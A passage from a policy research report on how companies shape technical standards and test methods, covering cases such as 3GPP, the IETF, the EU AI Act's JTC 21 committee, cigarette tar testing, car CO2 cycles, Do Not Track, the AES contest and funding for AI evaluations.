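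Leiponen found that taking part in consortia increased firms' contributions to new 3GPP specifications. Connections made in consortia also helped companies with change requests, which ask a committee to alter a specification it is already developing.

This evidence from natural experiments is much stronger than the 2005 comparison, but companies may have a say in whether their consortium merges, and the new entrants presumably chose when to arrive. The result on contributions measures effort, because a company can submit a lot of text that the committee rejects. The result on change requests comes closer to showing whose text the committee accepted.

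*Competing through cooperation* (Leiponen, 2006), an earlier version of the study, suggests that influence builds on itself. External consortia helped firms contribute more, and a firm that became central to the technical committees could then influence the outcome further through change requests.

Delcamp and Leiponen (2014), in *Innovating standards through informal consortia*, combined the membership of 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005 with citations in patents essential to the UMTS standard. A patent is essential if a company can't build to the standard without using it. Firms that met in informal, technically oriented consortia were more likely to cite each other's patents in later essential patents. This suggests the consortia helped companies coordinate their research, though citations can't show which company got the better deal in the standard.

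According to Leiponen, Weiss and Sirbu found in 1990 that committees were more likely to choose a proposal when larger firms backed it and when its supporters submitted more technical contributions. Technical superiority didn't seem to make a significant difference. This suggests that committees don't simply pick the best engineering, though outside researchers may struggle to measure which design is better.

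AI companies have industry groups too, including the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI, whose principles both TechNet and CCIA endorsed in their letters about agents. The mobile phone studies suggest that researchers should look at what companies agree on in these groups before a standards committee meets. The comparison is limited because phone companies needed some standard for their phones to work with other companies' networks, while an AI developer might be happy with none.

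Most firms in 3GPP weren't trying to influence the standard. Leiponen thought they had probably joined to learn about new technology and find out what the leading companies were planning. Anyone counting company names on an AI committee should allow for the same possibility.

### When commercial stakes rise

Early participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) were mostly academic and government researchers. By 1993 about half came from private organisations, and by 2001 more than 80% did. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012; details in the 2010 manuscript) links a slowdown in the IETF's work over roughly this period to conflicts over who would gain from each standard.

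Simcoe studied 2,601 drafts submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest with the "suit-to-beard" ratio, his name for the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that were dot-com or dot-net in the year before a draft was submitted.

Difficult technical problems could both attract companies and take longer to solve, making companies look responsible for delays they hadn't caused. To check for this, Simcoe compared standards with informational and experimental documents. The IETF reviews these documents the same way as standards, often in the same working group, but doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If companies were only drawn to harder subjects, both kinds of document should have taken longer in groups with more private-sector participants.

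Standards and the other documents both took longer over the years, but only the standards took longer where private-sector participation was higher. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added about 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. A typical committee's private-sector share rose by 30 percentage points during the 1990s, which corresponds to about eight more months of deliberation. The average standard in the sample took 774 days.

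The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that authors moved controversial proposals off the standards track. The effect was strongest near the applications people use, where new standards were most likely to threaten a company's product. One committee on instant messaging received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL while the two companies were competing for that market.

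Standards with academic or non-profit authors took another three to six months. Simcoe suggests that these authors find it harder to offer concessions. A large company can license its patents to a rival, or give way in one committee in return for support in another, but an academic who works on one or two standards has little to trade. A trade union on an AI committee would similarly have little to offer.

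The study doesn't record whose proposals won. Delay also isn't always bad, since a committee that keeps working may find a better design. The suit-to-beard ratio is a proxy for how much money is at stake, so the result doesn't mean that sending a few more company employees to a meeting would slow the committee by a predictable number of weeks.

### Europe hands the details to a committee

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in education, employment and the courts. Providers must manage risks, look after their data and make their systems accurate and transparent. The Act gives little detail on how much accuracy is enough or how to test for bias. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply these details in standards, which their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing.

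Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities will assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies don't have to use the standard, but it will usually be the easiest way to comply. For most high-risk systems, companies will also carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

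EU product standards used to deal with things like whether a toy catches fire. With the AI Act, lawmakers are using them to protect fundamental rights for the first time. European businesses told the Commission in 2020 that discrimination was a concern, but JTC 21 has to decide what a company must do about it.

Standards committees often answer such questions by listing steps to follow. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, conceded to Corporate Europe Observatory that this approach can make it harder to enforce a particular result. Shrishak gave the example of a company that completes every required step for finding and reducing bias but still sells a system that harms people.

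The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it would check that tests in the standards were reproducible and could demonstrate compliance objectively. It also wants requirements to apply to the product and its properties, not to the company's competence or resources. The committee's choices will therefore affect which evaluations companies run much more directly than a letter to NIST could.

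### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat didn't answer a request for one from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others from posts and conference profiles, and found 143 people in total. It also looked at national AI committees that publish their membership.

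| Committee | Business | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found) | 54 from corporations, 24 from consultancies | 23, including think tanks | 13 |
| France (AFNOR) | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI, 89 members) | More than half | About one in five | 2 people |

Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the people it identified represented business, counting corporations and consultancies together. Corporations alone made up 38%, so the majority depends on counting the consultants. The group's sources said large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. That may be true of some of the 24 consultants, but they don't have to reveal their clients, so outsiders can't check.

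There is at least one bias in who mentions the committee on LinkedIn, because consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21. The campaign group saw no reason to expect any bias. Its list was also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200.

In that response, the Commission accepted that industry still had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that consumer, worker and rights organisations were much better represented than in work on other safety laws.

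The committee then sent its members a questionnaire in March 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the results showed civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This and the campaign group's count could both be roughly right, although they seem to conflict. If self-employed consultants described themselves as independent, the questionnaire would have counted them with civil society and academics rather than with industry. The results also depend on which members responded.

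Hallensleben said that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". A multinational can also join several national bodies at once. One expert described hearing people from seven countries express very similar opinions at a meeting, then realising that they all had the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation has to present the position its members agreed on.

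Other organisations also hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads a smaller task group on inclusiveness. Counting members by employer does not show who leads these groups, or distinguish the five people who write from the dozens who rarely speak.

Membership records are good evidence of who has access to a committee, and attendance or contributions would show who puts in the effort. To learn whose text was adopted, a researcher would also need successive drafts and the objections to them, but CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies.

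The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes a rule against revealing other participants' identity or employer. The Commission quotes a fuller version, in which the rule applies only when someone uses information that isn't in the official minutes, so it is narrower than the group implies.

### A fight over the meaning of risk

One dispute did become public. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI in an organisation. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor on the same subject.

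ISO's definition of risk covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the expert, the ISO definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights", and nobody on the international committee had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the standard's concept of risk and overall purpose differed from the Act's.

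This looks like an attempt to set the agenda, since a definition of risk determines what a company has to look for. It failed, at least in its original form, even though large companies were well represented and one of their employees drafted the text. Opponents could cite the Act, and the Commission could refuse to approve the result. NIST's voluntary guidance has no equivalent check. However, most of the account of the companies' motives comes from one anonymous expert, and a company that sells in many countries has an ordinary reason to want a single international standard.

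### Late standards and a voluntary code

The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Simcoe's study offers a less sinister possible explanation, that participants hold out for the version that suits them without wanting a delay. The committee also had the unusually difficult job of turning fundamental rights into technical requirements.

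JTC 21 was due to deliver its standards by August 2025. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reported in advance that the committee would miss the deadline. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of detail in their technical requirements. The Commission told the Ombudsman, whose inquiry began in September 2025, that none of the standards had yet reached the Official Journal.

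By December 2025 the committee had a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC. Time limits make it harder to delay a standard by raising one objection after another. They could also hurt small organisations, which need longer to read a draft and agree on a reply.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the EU also postponed the legal duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June 2026. As of December 2026, the earlier date is a year away. The delay gives companies more time to comply, but small firms that were counting on the standards for guidance must wait longer for them.

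The EU instead used a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The code gives developers detailed guidance on meeting their obligations under the Act. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the drafting, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The chairs included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several other academics.

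Corporate Europe Observatory objected that model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend. It expected the companies to do most of the work on the contents, and it expected the result to be a checklist. Such workshops give companies an advantage over people who can only send written comments, but they are also an efficient way to find out what a developer can measure, which academics and campaigners may not know.

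Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures to prevent misuse and strengthen cybersecurity, though the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse. They still worry that leaving so much to developers' discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents.

Developers' access to the chairs didn't keep misuse out of the code. But leading developers had already written about misuse in their own safety policies, so they had less reason to resist its inclusion than they might have had with a subject they hoped to avoid.

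## Earlier standards in which the test method was contested

The European committee writing standards for the AI Act argued over whether "risk" meant risk to a company or to the public. It is too early to know how its choices will work in practice, but some older disputes over measurement have a longer record. Disputes over cigarettes, cars and online tracking left the public with a misleading measure or no enforced measure. A dispute over encryption ended with a standard that companies around the world use.

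### Cigarettes and the smoking machine

In the 1960s, officials wanted to compare how much tar and nicotine different cigarettes deliver. People smoke in different ways, so laboratories used a machine that takes puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals. A pad traps the particles in the smoke, and technicians weigh them and subtract the water and nicotine to get the "tar" figure. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a test of this kind in 1967, and ISO later published a similar one as an international standard.

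Cigarette companies shaped ISO's version through CORESTA, a research organisation that the industry dominated. CORESTA developed the methods and compared results between laboratories, and ISO's tobacco committee then turned CORESTA's recommendations into standards. In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris employee estimated that the industry made up about 80% of the committee. He recommended doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then getting ISO to endorse it. Of the 52 people who attended the committee's 1995 meeting in South Africa, only seven, not counting two from the secretariat, said they represented a national standards body.

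The machine's main weakness was that it left the tiny holes in the filter open, whereas smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers. The holes let in air, which dilutes the smoke and lowers the tar reading. Smokers also take bigger or more frequent puffs when the smoke is weak, because they want the nicotine. A cigarette could therefore score low on the test and still give a smoker much more tar than the machine measured. Companies sold such cigarettes as "light" or "mild".

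The FTC intended the test to measure what a cigarette produced when a machine smoked it, so that people could compare brands, and never to predict what a person would inhale. This is a reasonable defence of the original method, but it does much less to justify using the results to suggest that some cigarettes were less harmful.

Competition between companies exposed part of the problem. In the early 1980s, British American Tobacco (BAT) advertised its Barclay brand as having only 1 mg of tar. Smokers' lips blocked the air channels in Barclay's filter, and with the channels blocked the reading was 5 mg. Philip Morris complained that the test didn't suit this design. BAT replied, correctly, that all ventilated cigarettes gave smokers more tar than the machine measured, which was also a problem for Philip Morris.

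Philip Morris and BAT argued about this at ISO meetings for several years. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for filters like Barclay's, without changing the measurements for ordinary ventilated cigarettes. Philip Morris had a reason to expose BAT's advantage, but both companies benefited from the flaw in the ordinary measurements, so neither had a reason to fix it.

Published studies, including some the industry paid for, had shown for decades that smokers took in more than the machine measured. The companies' role in the ISO committee became much clearer after they settled US lawsuits in 1998 and had to release internal documents.

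One of those documents describes how Philip Morris prepared for a European limit of 15 mg of tar when Marlboro was delivering about 15.5 mg. The company spent three years harmonising the test methods that different countries used, and under the new ISO method Marlboro measured about 14.5 mg. The manager who wrote the memo pointed out that the product had never changed. Harmonisation also had an ordinary purpose, because the national methods gave tar readings that differed by about 10%.

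Canada later required an additional, more intense test. The EU kept using ISO's method for its tar limits, partly because there was no other international standard. ISO published its own intense method in 2018. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* gives the settings for both.

| Setting | Standard ISO method | ISO Intense method |
|---|---|---|
| Size of puff | 35 ml | 55 ml |
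| Length of puff | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Puffs per minute | 1 | 2 |
| Holes in the filter | Open | Fully blocked |

The intense machine draws 110 ml a minute, about three times as much as the standard one, but its results aren't the "true" figures either. *Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke*, which describes a World Health Organization proposal, compares results for Philip Morris brands under three sets of machine settings. The amount of each toxic substance per milligram of nicotine depended on the settings, and a full description of the smoke would probably require tests at many more settings.

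### Cars and the laboratory driving cycle

Since 2009, EU law has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells. The official figures come from a laboratory test in which a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers. The old pattern, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), lasted about 20 minutes and included only gentle acceleration.

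The NEDC was already in use when the EU adopted its CO2 limits, so carmakers can't have designed the test to get around them. They did influence the results, however. Clean Energy Wire (2024) reports that manufacturers determine the official values in their own laboratory tests. A company with a limit to meet had good reason to prepare its cars for the 20-minute test, and eventually to design them for it.

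The test increasingly underestimated how much fuel cars used on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the gap for more than a decade. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026), Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff report that real CO2 emissions exceeded the official figures by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. An earlier ICCT series put the gap at 8% in 2001 and 38% in 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT* page.

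Some gap is unavoidable. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the research, confirms that driving style, traffic and a car's equipment all strongly affect fuel use. But drivers' habits would have had to get much worse every year to explain how fast the gap grew.

Drivers and fleet managers keep records of the fuel they buy, so finding this out did not require a court order. The ICCT (2016) combined data from fuel cards, company cars, road tests by car magazines, and Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their mileage and fuel. Hundreds of thousands of drivers' records show a clear trend, although a single record proves very little.

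The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) gradually replaced the NEDC from 2017. The ICCT (2015) had predicted that the new test would roughly halve the gap, but warned that it might contain new loopholes that would let the gap grow again. Both predictions held up fairly well. The table gives the gaps that Díaz and colleagues found.

| Official test | Source of road data | Cars registered in | Gap |
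|---|---|---|---|
| NEDC | Drivers' records | 2018 | 30% |
| WLTP | Drivers' records | 2018 | About 8% |
| WLTP | Drivers' records | 2023 | 12% |
| WLTP | On-board meters | 2021 | 18% |
| WLTP | On-board meters | 2023 | 19% |
| WLTP, plug-in hybrids | On-board meters | 2021 | 265% |
| WLTP, plug-in hybrids | On-board meters | 2023 | 401% |

The on-board meters resulted from the earlier dispute. EU law has required them in new cars since 2021, and the European Environment Agency publishes the data. According to the European Commission, the law also requires national authorities to check the official values by testing cars already in use.

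The carmakers' association, ACEA, preferred the meters to drivers' records. When the ICCT reported a 14% gap for cars registered in 2022, ACEA objected that the ICCT's data weren't "fully representative" and that the meters were the only official source, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. ACEA had a point about the data, but the meters have since shown a larger gap for that year, 18%.

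Díaz and colleagues think the two sources differ mainly because drivers' records come mostly from private cars, while the meters also cover company cars. The meter data for 2023 covered only 13% of that year's new cars with engines and may include too many expensive models.

The official figures for plug-in hybrids are so inaccurate because these cars can run on a battery or on fuel, and the test formula assumes a certain share of electric driving. Suppose a car emits 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre on fuel and none on its battery. If the formula assumes that 80% of driving is electric, the official figure is 30 grams. If the owner drives only 30% of the distance on the battery, the real figure is 105 grams, three and a half times the official one, even if the laboratory measured the engine perfectly.

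These gaps affected what the climate rules achieved. Official average emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding fully electric cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the estimated real figure by 1%, so an official who looked only at the test results would have thought that cars with engines were getting much cleaner.

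The EU corrected the hybrid formula in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. In June 2026, a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending future corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). The dispute has moved from the driving cycle to one assumption in the calculation, which far fewer people are likely to notice.

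A laboratory test can match real use more closely than this. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* (2017) reports an ICCT comparison which found that the fuel figures given to American buyers were very close to average use on the road.

### Do Not Track and the meaning of "tracking"

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent websites a signal asking them not to track the user. Someone had to decide what counted as tracking before anyone could check whether a website had complied.

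The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, set up a working group that first met in September 2011. Its members included browser makers, advertising companies, privacy groups and academics. W3C's *ISSUE-5* (2011), a page opened that month, set out the basic disagreement over what "tracking" meant. Some people thought it meant recording everything a user did, even on a single site, while others thought it meant following a user from one company's site to another's. Members were still exchanging emails about the definition in 2015.

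The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a group of advertising trade associations, initially supported Do Not Track. In February 2012 it said it expected to make browser signals work within nine months, according to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on What Base Text to Use* (2013). The following month, the FTC said a Do Not Track system should stop both targeted advertisements and most collection of data about people's behaviour.

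The DAA's own 2013 proposal was much narrower. The law firm Perkins Coie explained in *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) that companies would have kept fewer records of the exact pages a person visited, but could still have collected and used general information about their interests, such as "interested in travel". An amendment quoted in an email from Chapell (2013), a participant, limited "tracking" to browsing activity "linked to a specific user, computer, or device". A company that deleted the list of travel websites a person had visited, but kept the label "interested in travel", could have told users that it wasn't tracking them.

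In July 2013, the working group's chairs rejected the proposal as a starting point for the standard. W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track* quotes their view that it was "at odds with our chartered aims and the weight of group consensus". The chairs also wanted a standard that would significantly change existing practice and that browser makers could explain to ordinary users.

People other than advertisers also disliked the process. Roy Fielding of Adobe complained that the definition of tracking in the chairs' preferred text was "overly broad" and that the chairs hadn't considered objections to it. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford, resigned from the group because he saw no realistic route to agreement.

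The DAA withdrew on 17 September 2013. In the withdrawal letter, Mastria (2013) complained that after two years the group still hadn't defined tracking or the harm it was trying to prevent. He also repeated an earlier argument that W3C's methods suited "complex technology issues, not complex public policy matters". His criticism was fair, although the DAA had helped cause the deadlock.

In an email that Hobaugh (2013) quoted, Peter Swire, who had recently stepped down as co-chair, replied that the DAA was using his decisions as a convenient excuse to leave. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* argues that the DAA's opposition was one of the main reasons the process had stalled. Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* reports that some associations on the DAA's board nonetheless decided to stay.

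The group carried on for more than five years and agreed on a definition of tracking. Its final document, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, eds., 2019), defines tracking as collecting data about a user "across multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. All the sites one company controls can count as a single context if users can easily discover the connection. A large company could therefore combine data from its search engine, video site and email service without this counting as tracking.

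The document also doesn't require websites to do anything when they receive the signal. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) contains the group's separate rules for how websites should respond, but it was published as a final note without the status of a W3C standard. Jia (2019) announced that W3C had closed the group because websites and browsers hadn't adopted the system.

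The advertisers didn't get the definition they wanted, but they didn't need it, because voluntary standards, like NIST's voluntary guidance, have no effect if companies ignore them. The advertisers' departure probably wasn't the only reason the standard failed, since Fielding and Singer also mention a lack of planned support from browser makers.

### Encryption and an open contest

NIST got a much better result when it replaced the US government's main encryption standard. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The old standard, from the 1970s, used keys so short that by 1998 a purpose-built machine could find one in 56 hours.

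NIST also had a problem with trust. In 1993 the government had promoted the Clipper chip, which used a secret encryption method and let officials with a court order unscramble messages. Five outside experts examined the method and found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the system for recovering keys. Smid (2021), author of *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* and leader of NIST's work on that standard, wonders whether a larger group would have caught the flaw sooner.

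NIST asked for public comments on how it would test candidates for the new standard before it asked for the candidates themselves. It published draft requirements and criteria in January 1997 and discussed them at an open workshop in April. Participants recommended that the standard support keys of 128 and 256 bits. Critics had attacked NIST for twenty years over the length of the old standard's keys, so it helped that outsiders had agreed on the new lengths.

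NIST then invited anyone to submit an encryption method. The rules required each entry to be public, and NIST wanted the winner to be free to use worldwide. It received 15 complete entries from 10 countries, submitted by companies such as IBM, Deutsche Telekom and Japan's NTT, and by academics and independent researchers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the Clipper chip's encryption method, chose not to enter. Smid thinks an NSA victory would have made some people suspect that NIST had rigged the contest.

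The test had gaps too. Few academics came to the first workshop, so NIST held later meetings next to cryptography conferences that academics already attended. Speed was hard to compare because it depended on the computer and the programmer, and NIST checked its results against those of outside testers. No one could test the entries against attacks that hadn't been invented. NIST never worked out what it would do if the NSA found a weakness and insisted on keeping it secret, but that situation never arose.

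Cryptographers found other weaknesses quickly because so many people were looking for them. At the first conference, in August 1998, they suggested attacks on entries while the designers were in the room. By the second conference, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 entries. NIST asked attendees there which entries should go through. Rijndael, by two Belgian researchers, got 77 votes in favour and one against, while Deutsche Telekom's entry got one in favour and 84 against. NIST treated the votes as unofficial feedback, but its five finalists were the five most popular entries.

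NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. According to NIST's *AES Development*, the agency had confirmed by 2020 that more than 5,700 products and programs implemented the standard correctly. In *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (Jackson, 2001), Edward Roback of NIST said that companies "all want to be first" to have their products evaluated, a big change from the Clipper chip.

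Smid led the project, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But others could check most of the important decisions because the entries, the attacks and many of the comments were public.

### Why the encryption contest worked

Public comment and competing companies weren't enough by themselves. The Do Not Track group had both and worked largely in public, but it still failed. The encryption contest differed in several other ways.

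A successful attack on an encryption method is also much easier to prove than harm from tracking. If a researcher shows how to recover the key, other people can repeat the work, so it doesn't matter whether the researcher works for a rival. In the Do Not Track group, members could agree on what data a company kept and still disagree about whether that counted as tracking.

Companies also wanted the test for encryption to be hard. Banks that buy encryption want it to be secure, and a company loses customers if its product turns out to be weak. American firms also needed a standard that foreign buyers would trust. In contrast, cigarette and car companies gained from flattering test results, and advertisers would have lost data under a strict definition of tracking.

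The encryption contest also gave companies a reason to expose each other's mistakes, and no weakness in the test helped all the entrants at once. In the cigarette dispute, Philip Morris attacked BAT's special filter, but both companies sold ventilated cigarettes, so they dropped the argument when it threatened them both.

NIST also kept control of the decision. Entrants could argue about the results, but NIST published the rules in advance and picked the winner. On ISO's tobacco committee, people from the industry wrote the method and made up most of the membership. At W3C, the chairs could reject the advertisers' text but couldn't make anyone adopt the alternative.

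Finally, NIST had left out the most divisive question, whether the government should be able to read people's messages, which was the subject of the Clipper chip dispute. For AES, NIST asked only for a strong and efficient encryption method, a goal that nearly all the participants shared. The contest might have gone much worse if NIST had also asked them to agree on police access.

AI risks vary in the same way. Prompt injection is fairly like an attack on an encryption method, because an outsider can show that it works and companies want to sell agents that resist it. Discrimination and harm to bystanders are more like tracking, because people first have to agree on what counts as discrimination or harm. An open contest might therefore produce good tests for the first kind of risk while work on tests for the second kind stalls.

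### How a test method sets an agenda

In each of the first three disputes, whoever defined the measurement decided which harms became visible. A government begins with a broad worry, such as smokers' health or climate change, and adopts a test that produces a number under fixed conditions. Laws, labels and taxes then refer to that number, and companies work to improve it. Harm that occurs outside the test conditions doesn't affect the number, so officials can see progress where there is little or none.

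This is a practical version of the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz described. A tobacco company doesn't need to lobby against a limit on what smokers really inhale if no official figure for it exists. Critics first have to develop a second measurement and persuade people to trust it. The ICCT could do this for cars because some of the millions of people who buy fuel record how much they buy. Few outsiders have similar records of what happens inside an AI company's systems.

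The mechanism can work without a conspiracy. European officials were using the NEDC before carmakers had any CO2 limits to meet, yet the gap still grew once the results mattered. It can also work when industry doesn't control the definition. The advertisers lost the argument over the wording, but websites could keep tracking people because nobody had to follow the standard.

The cases suggest that in comments on AI tests, the risk a comment names may matter less than the test settings it proposes, such as which tools an agent has, how hard the attacker tries and what counts as a failure. A company could support testing for a risk and also ask for conditions under which its model is unlikely to fail. A researcher counting themes would probably record the company's letter as a request for more safety testing.

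TechNet asked for realistic conditions in tests of AI agents. That request isn't suspicious in itself, since more realistic tests would have produced worse results for cigarettes and cars. For rare disasters, though, a realistic test would be more lenient than an artificial one.

### The limits of well-known cases

These four cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often companies distort a test. Thousands of industry-written standards, for things like screws and bank cards, work well enough that nobody studies them. Counting only the scandals makes industry influence look more harmful than it usually is.

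The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because flawed tests may go unnoticed in industries with no lawsuits and no independent data. Researchers know about the tobacco committee because lawsuits forced companies to publish their letters, and about the fuel gap because drivers kept records. Similarly, people remember the encryption contest as a success, but other open contests may have failed without attracting attention.

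A fairer study would choose the standards before looking at the results. For example, a researcher could take every test method that one committee approved over ten years, record who drafted each one, and compare its results with independent measurements from real use. That would show how often industry-written tests fail compared with other tests.

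## Which AI evaluations get funded, and whether comments explain it

Somebody has to pay to develop and run tests for AI risks. If industry comments decide which risks get tested, funding for a risk should arrive after companies and their associations ask for it, and nothing else should explain the funding better. The public record of spending is incomplete, but it shows that in some cases the funding came before the requests.

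### The public budget

Congress gave CAISI, NIST's testing centre, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI in a single investigation in 2026, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At that rate, the full $10 million would cover the AI used in 25 investigations, with nothing left for staff.

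In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that in mid-November the House and Senate had still not agreed on science budgets and faced a deadline of 11 December.

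A single total can't show how much the centre spends on each risk, but its published work follows its mandate, which names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company did so through a partnership with the centre, by then called CAISSI. In November NIST published draft SP 2400-801, on how to measure the extra ability that people gain from AI. NIST wrote the draft before asking for comments, so the comments can't explain why it exists, though they could still change the test conditions it recommends.

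Scale had already agreed to test models for the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* says the tests might cover maths, reasoning and coding, and that the institute would use the results to inform standards. Scale also sells training data to AI developers. A company with such an agreement can affect what the government measures much more directly than one that writes a letter.

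NIST's other new programme has little to do with the risks in the dockets. In July 2026 the agency launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models' performance in select areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It tests models on hidden data, so developers can't train on the answers. NIST's announcement lists three initial tasks, all involving image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None tests whether an agent resists prompt injection, the threat commenters had raised most often a few months earlier.

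Anyone can propose a task for the programme by supplying an original dataset that others can't access. A laboratory with thousands of unpublished images can do that much more easily than a tenants' group worried about biased housing software. The supply of data could therefore influence which tests NIST chooses, even if no one lobbies.

The committee that voted on CAISI's budget also provided an unusually clear example of what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making. Representative Luz Rivas planned to amend a bill on measuring data centres' energy and water use, so that NIST could better understand the effects on nearby communities. She said the majority threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she offered the amendment, and she didn't offer it. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that nobody should assume the committee would consider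 an amendment automatically.

If Rivas hadn't spoken up, the committee's votes wouldn't have shown that anyone wanted NIST to measure those effects. But Roll Call doesn't connect the dispute to a company, and Rivas didn't know whether Babin or his staff made the decision.

Britain has put some public money into a broader set of risks. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 300 applications and awarded 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting the "societal systems and critical infrastructure" that use AI. The grants total at most £4 million and won't necessarily produce tests, but they suggest that a government's interest in AI safety can extend beyond weapons and hacking.

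### Classified tests

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Mingyan Liu, describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order requires several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security do most of the work, while NIST is only consulted.

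The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models exceed the threshold. The government asks developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before they release them to "trusted partners", a group meant to include companies running critical infrastructure. Developers don't have to take part, so the order puts duties only on agencies.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A month later it still hadn't released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents,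 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

This secrecy has an obvious justification, since publishing a hacking test would help developers prepare for it and might help attackers too. But it also prevents the kind of comparison that revealed Amazon's 21 words in NIST's risk framework, so outsiders can't tell whether a company wrote half the benchmark or had no influence on it.

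### What AI developers pay for

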